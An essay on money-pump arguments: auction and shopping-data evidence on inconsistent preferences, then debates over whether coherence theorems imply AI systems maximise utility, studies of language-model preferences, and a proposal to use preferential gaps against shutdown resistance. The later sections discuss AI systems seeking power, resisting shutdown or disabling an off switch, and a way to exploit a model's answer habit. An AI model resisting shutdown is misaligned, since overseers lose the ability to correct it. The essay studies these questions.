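Suppose three people bid $9, $7 and $4 in an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If the winner values the item at $6, she has overpaid by $1 and has a reason to bid less next time. If she values it at $8, she has still bid too much, but she is happy with the result because she pays only $7. If the lowest bidder values the item at $1, he has overbid by $3 but never finds out, because he doesn't win. With enough repetition, the price should come to reflect the true valuation of whoever is on the margin between buying and not buying, but everyone else can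 stay inconsistent.

The evidence on preference reversal in such markets is mixed. In a 1996 experiment by Cox and Grether, participants sold bets in repeated auctions. Anyone who didn't want to sell could ask a high price and play the bet instead. In the paid second-price auctions, reversals fell from 29 out of 60 choices at the first auction to 18 at the fifth, going by the percentages in Braga's review. The usual imbalance also disappeared, so the remaining mistakes looked random. But these changes may have come from sellers following the market price rather than discovering their true preferences. The market price was the second-lowest offer, and sellers tended to move their offers towards it. This would lower the prices of the riskier bets most, since those prices varied most from person to person.

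Loomes and colleagues tried to remove this effect by using the median offer as the price. Their 175 students, in groups of five or seven, bought and sold two bets in six rounds of each auction. The computer asked each person a series of questions like "Would you pay this much?", and anyone who always said no kept her £9. One decision, chosen at random, took effect at the end.

| | Usual reversals | Opposite reversals |
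|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, round 1 | 49 | 10 |
| Selling prices, round 6 | 42 | 19 |
| Buying prices, round 1 | 39 | 10 |
| Buying prices, round 6 | 41 | 12 |

The total number of reversals went up slightly in both cases. The gap between what people would pay for a bet and what they would accept for it shrank, so the students had learned something. But six rounds of optional trading did far less to stop reversals than one or two compulsory losses had.

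Glenn Harrison calculated that inconsistent answers in one earlier experiment cost people an average of 0.64 cents per decision. Braga thinks this may be a serious underestimate, because part of the cost depends on true valuations that nobody can observe. Still, people who can decline the bad trades may stay inconsistent because it does them so little harm.

People may be more consistent when the stakes are real and they have time to think. Peter Bohm asked 26 Swedish students who wanted a cheap used car to choose between a Volvo and an Opel and to bid for each. None of them bid more for the car they hadn't chosen, though four bid the same for both. But they had five days to decide about a single pair. Braga also doubts that choosing between a dull, reliable car and a more enjoyable one that might break down is much like choosing between the two bets.

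Competition might protect people even if they never learn. Suppose Jones would pay up to a dollar for each swap from vanilla to strawberry to chocolate and back to vanilla, and Mr Whippee charges her the full dollar. A second van can win her business by charging 50 cents, Mr Whippee can respond by charging 40, and they can keep undercutting each other until the price barely covers the cost of the exchange. David Laibson and Leeat Yariv argued in 2007 that competitive markets can protect people from exploitation in much this way, even when their preferences are unusual.

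However, competition removes the exploiter's profit without removing the cycle. If each swap costs the vans five cents in labour and spoons, Jones can still pay 15 cents over three swaps to end up with the vanilla she started with. Competition also requires a second seller. Mr. S. can get a different rank at his university only from his own department head, so no rival can undercut the bribes. If money pumps are worth looking for anywhere, it is probably where one party controls all the alternatives and leaving is difficult, as with an employer or a landlord. In these cases it is also hardest to tell a pump from a closed menu.

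### Putting a price on inconsistent shopping

Economists also look for money pumps in records of what people buy. In 2011, Echenique, Lee and Shum proposed a money pump index, which puts a money value on inconsistencies in a household's purchases, and applied it to supermarket data. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2026) extends the idea. Its opening example, which I have put in terms of bread and milk, shows how such a calculation works.

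| | Price of bread | Price of milk | What she buys | What she pays | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | One loaf, two pints | $5 | $4 |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | Two loaves, one pint | $5 | $4 |

Each week, the shopper buys more of whichever food is more expensive. She chose each basket when the other was cheaper, so her purchases don't fit any single ranking on which more food is better. If she had bought the baskets in the opposite order, she would have paid $8 instead of $10 for the same food. An arbitrageur could make $2 by buying the cheaper basket each week and selling her the other one at the shop price.

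The original index and its successors differ in what they count:

- Echenique and colleagues take the mean or median amount that someone could extract over all the possible trading cycles in the data.
- Smeulders and colleagues, in 2013, take the largest amount from any one cycle.
- Lanier and colleagues take the total from the best rearrangement of all the purchases, so their figure is never lower than the other two.

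They prove that if the shopper's tastes stay the same and her satisfaction simply adds up over time, this total equals the least she could have overspent, whatever those tastes are. This makes it a good measure of waste.

The arbitrageur who takes $2 from the shopper is imaginary, and her trades would be hard to carry out. In the first week, she has to hand over two pints of milk after buying only one, so she needs a spare pint in stock. She also has a loaf left over, which she must keep for a week and then sell as fresh. And she has to know what the shopper will buy next week and at what prices. Lanier and colleagues show that, over a long enough period, she can earn as much per week on average by knowing only how often each price and each basket turns up as she would with perfect foresight. Even then, she needs the shopper to buy everything from her.

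Even if the scheme worked, the shopper would pay $10 to the arbitrageur instead of $10 to the shop. She could refuse, but she would be no better off. She never held the $2 in savings, so she would only forgo a benefit, and it may not even be a benefit. If she had guests who drank a lot of milk in the first week, the same food in the opposite order would have been worth less to her.

The total can also be positive for someone whose preferences are orderly. Suppose a man buys one bottle of wine at $10 in a month when he is short of money, then two bottles at $20 each after a pay rise. He spends $50, but would have spent $40 if he had bought two bottles at $10 and one at $20. Lanier and colleagues' index is therefore $10, even though he simply bought more wine when he could afford it. Echenique and colleagues' index excludes his purchases because it counts only those that no single ranking could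 explain.

Mistakes about prices can have the same effect. Lanier and colleagues model a shopper who always buys what would suit her best at the prices she has in mind, which are sometimes out of date. The index registers a money pump even though her preferences contain no cycle, and she could stop the waste by checking the price labels.

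## AI systems and sequences they cannot decline

Writers on AI risk use money pumps to support the prediction that sufficiently advanced AI systems will act like expected-utility maximisers. They argue that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes follow a strategy that is worse for it than another it could have followed, and that sufficiently advanced systems won't do this. Many of these writers expect such systems to seek power and resist shutdown.

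### The coherence claim

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, sets out the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). His first example is a money pump in which someone with cyclic preferences over pizza toppings pays a penny and ends up with the slice he started with. In another example, Alice has eight apples and an orange, and after three trades she has five apples and an orange.

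Yudkowsky treats such cases as instances of a large family of "coherence theorems". *Coherence theorems*, an article on Arbital, the website for which he wrote the essay, gives the general idea that an agent whose behaviour fits no consistent ranking must be following a strategy that does worse than another.

Alice and the pizza eater could both have refused to trade and kept what they had. Keeping his money wouldn't help Robert, the hospital administrator in Yudkowsky's main example. He has $100 million to spend and wants only to save as many lives as possible, and unspent money saves nobody. He can spend $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child, or $10,000 on hygiene training that saves about a hundred patients. If he pays for the transplant but not the training, he could have saved more lives with the same money. His mistake is a forgone benefit, so it wouldn't count as exploitation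 by Gustafsson's standard.

This example also leaves room for preferential gaps. Suppose Robert can't decide how many pensioners' lives are worth one child's. To avoid wasting lives, he has to spend this year's budget as if he had settled on some rate. Switching to a different rate next year can waste lives even if the two budgets are separate. Suppose he saves five pensioners rather than one child this year, and one child rather than nine pensioners next year. The opposite choices would have saved four more pensioners and the same number of children. Still, he may not have preferred the rate he picked to other rates, so he can act consistently without having filled the gap.

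Yudkowsky adds that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation in complicated problems. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further, citing a proof that for a large class of utility functions, no agent can work out the coherent choices in a reasonable time. Even an agent with complete preferences would then have to approximate those choices.

Predicting how AI systems will behave also takes more than showing that a money pump is possible. Under Gustafsson's Principle of Preferential Invulnerability, one possible case is enough to make preferences irrational, but a loss that never happens puts no pressure on a real system to change. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) argues against critics such as Rohin Shah that coherence arguments imply a pressure on AI systems to pursue goals. But she grants that the situations in which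 an incoherent agent does worse may not arise.

### What the cited theorems prove

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley checks the results cited for the claim that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid such losses, and finds that none of them proves it.

| Result | What it proves | Why it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem | We can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms | It doesn't mention losses |
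| Savage's theorem | Much the same, but it derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | It doesn't mention losses |
| Dutch book theorems | Beliefs that break the probability axioms expose an agent to a sure loss | They put no conditions on preferences |
| Complete class theorem | No other policy beats an agent's policy if and only if that policy maximises expected utility for some probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

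Thornley thinks the mistake began when Steve Omohundro ignored completeness in a 2007 paper. Yudkowsky repeats Omohundro's example of someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and therefore wastes a lot of time in taxis. This is a good argument against cyclic preferences, but someone who can't rank the three cities has no reason to take a taxi from one to another.

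The dispute over money-pump arguments depends on whether the agent can refuse. An agent with a preferential gap can turn down the trade that would complete the pump without acting against any preference. Gustafsson answers that accepting the trade wouldn't be irrational, because of Decision-Tree Separability. In a footnote to *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley points out that a prediction about advanced AI systems needs a different premise, that what they are *disposed* to choose won't depend on options they can no longer reach. A system that followed either Thornley's rule about options it has turned down or Petersen's rule would make this premise false.

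Whether an AI system can follow such a rule depends partly on how its developers build it. A language model has no record of earlier trades unless the software around it supplies one. If the software presents each trade separately, the model can't take lost options into account, and Thornley's modified premise is true of it by design. Developers can change this by including a list of past offers in the prompt.

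### Replies to Thornley

One commenter on the essay proves a small coherence theorem of his own. Suppose an agent has a price, P(X, Y), that it would pay to move from X to Y. The price is negative if someone would have to pay the agent to move. If no round trip ever makes a profit for someone trading with the agent, then:

If P(X, Y) > 0 and P(Y, Z) > 0, then P(Z, X) < 0.

Otherwise, the agent would pay for the first two moves, make the third for free or for a further payment, and end up where it started. Thornley replies that this rules out only cycles. The commenter thinks the theorem assumes completeness because the agent has a price for every move. But an agent that demands $5 to swap an apple for an orange, and $5 to swap it back, also satisfies the theorem. It behaves like Smith's bettor, whose buying and selling prices differ. So even an agent that puts a price on everything may have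 gaps in its preferences.

Another commenter objects that one can easily imagine an extremely powerful AI that violates expected utility theory only in a tiny matter that never comes up. He also challenges Thornley to describe a powerful, economically useful system with incomplete preferences that doesn't seem stupid.

Wentworth and Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that a system with gaps in its preferences can do better, even by those preferences, if it commits to more complete ones. For example, the woman with the bruised apple could commit to taking the orange, which she could then swap for a fresh apple. Thornley replies in a comment on the post that this applies only to an agent with a "myopic veto rule", turning down any trade that ranks lower on one of its several utility functions. A woman who looks ahead can take the orange and swap it for the fresh apple without filling the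 gap in her preferences.

But AI systems often won't know which offers are coming. Thornley says that if an agent loses out for this reason, we can blame its lack of knowledge rather than its preferences. This is a good defence against the charge of irrationality but a weaker one against a prediction about what training will produce, because training that rewards good results will penalise a loss whatever caused it. Complete preferences wouldn't necessarily prevent the loss, though. A woman who prefers the bruised apple to the orange, and doesn't know about the second swap, also misses out on the fresh apple.

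*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* distinguishes avoiding money pumps from taking every certain gain. One character expects many real systems to do the first but thinks far fewer do the second. The other replies that an optimising system has an obvious reason not to pass up certain gains. I think taking certain gains is the more important standard for commercial AI, because a purchasing agent that refused every offer could never be pumped, but nobody would want to use it.

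### When doing nothing changes things

John Wentworth, posting as johnswentworth (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, considers an agent that takes an action at every time step. The current state and the action together determine the next state. In a setting like this, doing nothing is just one more action, and it may not leave the agent with what it had. This can happen to an AI agent in several ways:

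- **The environment changes.** An agent that controls a greenhouse can leave the vents alone, but the temperature will still rise at midday.
- **The task has a deadline.** An agent has to book a flight by 6 p.m. It can turn down fares all afternoon at no cost if prices hold steady, but if it turns down the last one, it fails at its task.
- **The instructions demand an answer.** A user tells a model to reply with only "A" or "B". The model starts with neither option, so it has nothing to keep.

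Even an agent with orderly preferences can lose from closed menus like these. If the greenhouse overheats because every vent is broken, the overheating is not evidence of whether the agent's preferences contain a cycle or a gap.

But the lack of a neutral action can cause trouble for an agent with gaps in its preferences if its designers confuse keeping what it has with doing nothing. Suppose an agent manages a company's data storage and can't rank supplier X against supplier Y, even if one of them costs $10 more. The agent can object to any change of supplier for free. In January, the contract will switch from X to Y unless the agent objects. In February, the contract will switch back to X for an extra $10 unless the agent objects.

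An agent that acts only when it prefers the result will stay silent both times and pay $10 more for the supplier it already had. Under the status-quo rule, it would object in January. An agent with complete and transitive preferences would object at least once, because if it liked Y at least as much as X, it would prefer Y to X with the extra charge.

When an adversary repeats an offer, the agent can still keep its holding by refusing every time, and software doesn't get tired of refusing. But language models usually choose their words partly at random. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, note that the standard sampling rule gives every possible output some chance of appearing. If a model refuses an offer 99% of the time, and each answer is independent, it has a 63% chance of accepting at least once in 100 attempts. This could happen even if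 the model's underlying preferences are perfectly orderly. The developer could prevent it by storing the model's first answer and reusing it.

### Do language models have cyclic preferences?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models on 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which it preferred, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". In most experiments, they asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options.

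In the largest models, less than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a cycle. A model that tossed a coin for each comparison would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so these models weren't answering at random. But there are about 20.7 million ways to choose three outcomes from 500, so even a 0.1% rate would imply around 20,000 cycles, and one cycle is enough for a money pump. Many of these cycles might come from chance variation in the model's choices between options it ranks about equally.

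It is also unclear how well such answers predict what a model would do with real offers. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility just over 60% of the time.

Buchanan and Foster gave twelve models a choice between investments, such as one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. The models scored at or near the maximum for transitivity. But moving an option on the menu, or adding a third investment that was clearly worse, could change how strongly a model favoured that option. Buchanan and Foster say these shifts affect a model's choice only when the model is close to indifferent.

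### Why a forced answer hides gaps

Mazeika and colleagues use "completeness" for how decisively and consistently a model answers, while Buchanan and Foster use it for the probability that the model picks one of the listed options. Neither is the sense that matters for money pumps. On Buchanan and Foster's measure, a model that can't rank two investments scores perfectly if it names one anyway and worse if it answers "neither".

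Mazeika and colleagues noticed that models sometimes pick the same letter regardless of the order of the options. For example, GPT-4o answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, both before and after they swapped the two. It preferred $10,000 to the car and the car to $1,000. They concluded that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference.

A preferential gap would produce the same answers as indifference. Most gaps disappear if one option becomes much better or worse, so we can't distinguish a gap from indifference using changes of $2,000 and $7,000. Offering $3,010 instead of $3,000 would be a better test. If GPT-4o was indifferent, it should choose the money in both orders, but if it had a gap, it might still answer "A".

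Their statistical evidence doesn't settle this either. They found that a utility model predicts choices better if it treats "always A" as a 50–50 split. The model gives each outcome an average utility, μ, and a spread, σ, and predicts choices with the formula:

P(X over Y) = Φ((μ_X − μ_Y) / √(σ_X² + σ_Y²))

Φ, the cumulative normal distribution function, converts the result into a probability. Suppose we measure utility in dollars, the car's utility has an average of 3,000 and a spread of 2,000, and the utilities of sums of money have almost no spread. The formula then predicts that GPT-4o will choose $2,900 over the car 48% of the time and $3,100 over the car 52% of the time, but will almost always choose $3,100 over $2,900. We would expect the same behavior from an agent with a gap in its preferences, so a utility model can fit the data well even if the preferences are incomplete.

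The habit of answering "A" could also help an exploiter. In the Single-Souring Money Pump, he can't tell from the agent's preferences whether it will accept the trades. But suppose he gives GPT-4o $3,000, offers to swap it for the car, and then offers to swap the car for $2,990, listing the swap as option A each time. If the model has a preferential gap between the car and $3,000 and sticks to its habit, it will accept both trades and lose $10. If it is indifferent between the two, it should refuse the second trade.

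*Incoherent Values?* (2026) also forces models to choose, even when it lets them reason first. It compares different levels of one option with a fixed alternative, so its design could help detect gaps if models were allowed to choose neither.

### When models may choose neither

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when comparing values such as truthfulness and privacy. Between 48.2% and 100% of the answers were neutral, depending on the model. Forced choices had therefore hidden many neutral answers.

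These answers may not all have been preferential gaps. "Equal Preference" sounds like indifference, and "Depends" may mean the question is too vague. Someone might reasonably refuse to rank truthfulness against privacy in general and still have a clear preference in every specific case. When Mahajan and colleagues used specific dilemmas instead, Llama models mostly chose one option, but some small Mistral models gave neutral answers almost every time.

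The neutral answers seem to carry information. When Mahajan and colleagues forced one large Llama model to choose in both tasks, the correlation between its stated ranking of values and its choices in the dilemmas was about 0.2. When they allowed neutral answers in the first task only, it rose to about 0.7. This suggests that the forced answers included many comparisons on which the model had no firm view. When they allowed neutral answers in both tasks, the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below, because too few definite choices remained.

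A model may also fail to decline when it should. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) added "none of the above" to problems that ask a model to select an option meeting certain requirements. The four models tested never chose it when a correct option existed. When none did, GPT-5.2 chose it 61% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 59%, an open model with 120 billion parameters 56%, and a Claude 4.5 model only 3%. These problems have right answers, so the results don't measure the models' own preferences, but they show that an agent given a way to refuse won't necessarily use it.

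### A missing experiment

None of these studies gives a model a holding and then offers it a series of trades. There doesn't seem to be a published experiment that puts an AI agent through a sequence of trades it can't decline, as Chu and Chu did with people.

Research on AI agents in markets has so far addressed a different question. Buchanan and Foster cite a 2025 experiment by Imas, Lee and Misra on people delegating decisions to AI without fully specifying what they want. When many people do this in the same market, the models' default attitudes to risk affect who gets what. A user may do badly because her agent is more cautious than she is, even if its preferences contain no cycles or gaps. If an agent did have cyclic preferences, the user, rather than the agent, would lose money.

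A useful experiment would run the same trades with and without the option to refuse. If an agent lost money only when it couldn't refuse, we would need to check whether an agent with orderly preferences would have lost money too. Varying whether the agent can see its earlier trades would also help, since an agent that forgets them can't follow Thornley's rule.

### Building gaps in on purpose

In a 2024 post, *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution*, Thornley proposes using preferential gaps to make AI systems safer. Such a system would care about doing its job well but have no preference about whether someone shuts it down.

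Suppose a delivery robot prefers delivering more parcels to fewer. If it were indifferent between shutting down after 40 parcels and staying on to deliver 100, it would prefer staying on to deliver 101 to shutting down after 40, so it would have a reason to stop people from pressing its off switch. If it instead had a preferential gap between shutting down and delivering 100, the extra parcel needn't make it prefer staying on. Posting as EJT on the forum LessWrong, Thornley suggests that an agent whose goal applies only if its plan passes a check might also need incomplete preferences. To be useful, the agent has to prefer some passing plans to others. If it also has no preference about whether its plan passes, it can't be indifferent between failing and each of the passing plans.

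A gap by itself doesn't make the robot safe, for the same reason that the Single-Souring Money Pump isn't forcing. The robot can either allow the shutdown or resist it without acting against its preferences. It therefore needs a further rule, such as comparing outcomes in which it stays on only with each other, and likewise for outcomes in which it shuts down. If disabling the switch meant delivering one parcel fewer when it stayed on, the robot would then have a reason not to disable it.

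The status-quo rule protects an agent with gaps in its preferences from money pumps, but if the robot counts being switched on as part of its holding, the rule also requires it to stay on. Thornley's rule about options already turned down doesn't favour staying on in this way.

Gaps may also not survive training. Petersen's theorems suggest that developers needn't remove them just to prevent sure losses. But reinforcement learning, which trains a system by scoring its behaviour, can push the system towards a complete ranking. If the score is the number of parcels delivered, staying on to deliver 100 scores higher than shutting down after 40, so the robot may learn to prefer staying on. To preserve the gap, the developers would have to avoid rewarding the robot for staying on, perhaps by comparing its score only with scores from other runs of the same length.

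Other training methods could make this easier. Mazeika and colleagues changed a small Llama model's preferences by giving it a target probability for each pair of options, based on the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. In principle, a developer could set the target at 50% both for A against B and for a slightly improved A against B, while training the model to always choose the improved A over A. Buchanan and Foster trained a model to match chosen attitudes to risk with high precision, which shows that fine-tuning can instil a particular preference. But neither experiment tried to create a gap or tested whether one would survive further training.
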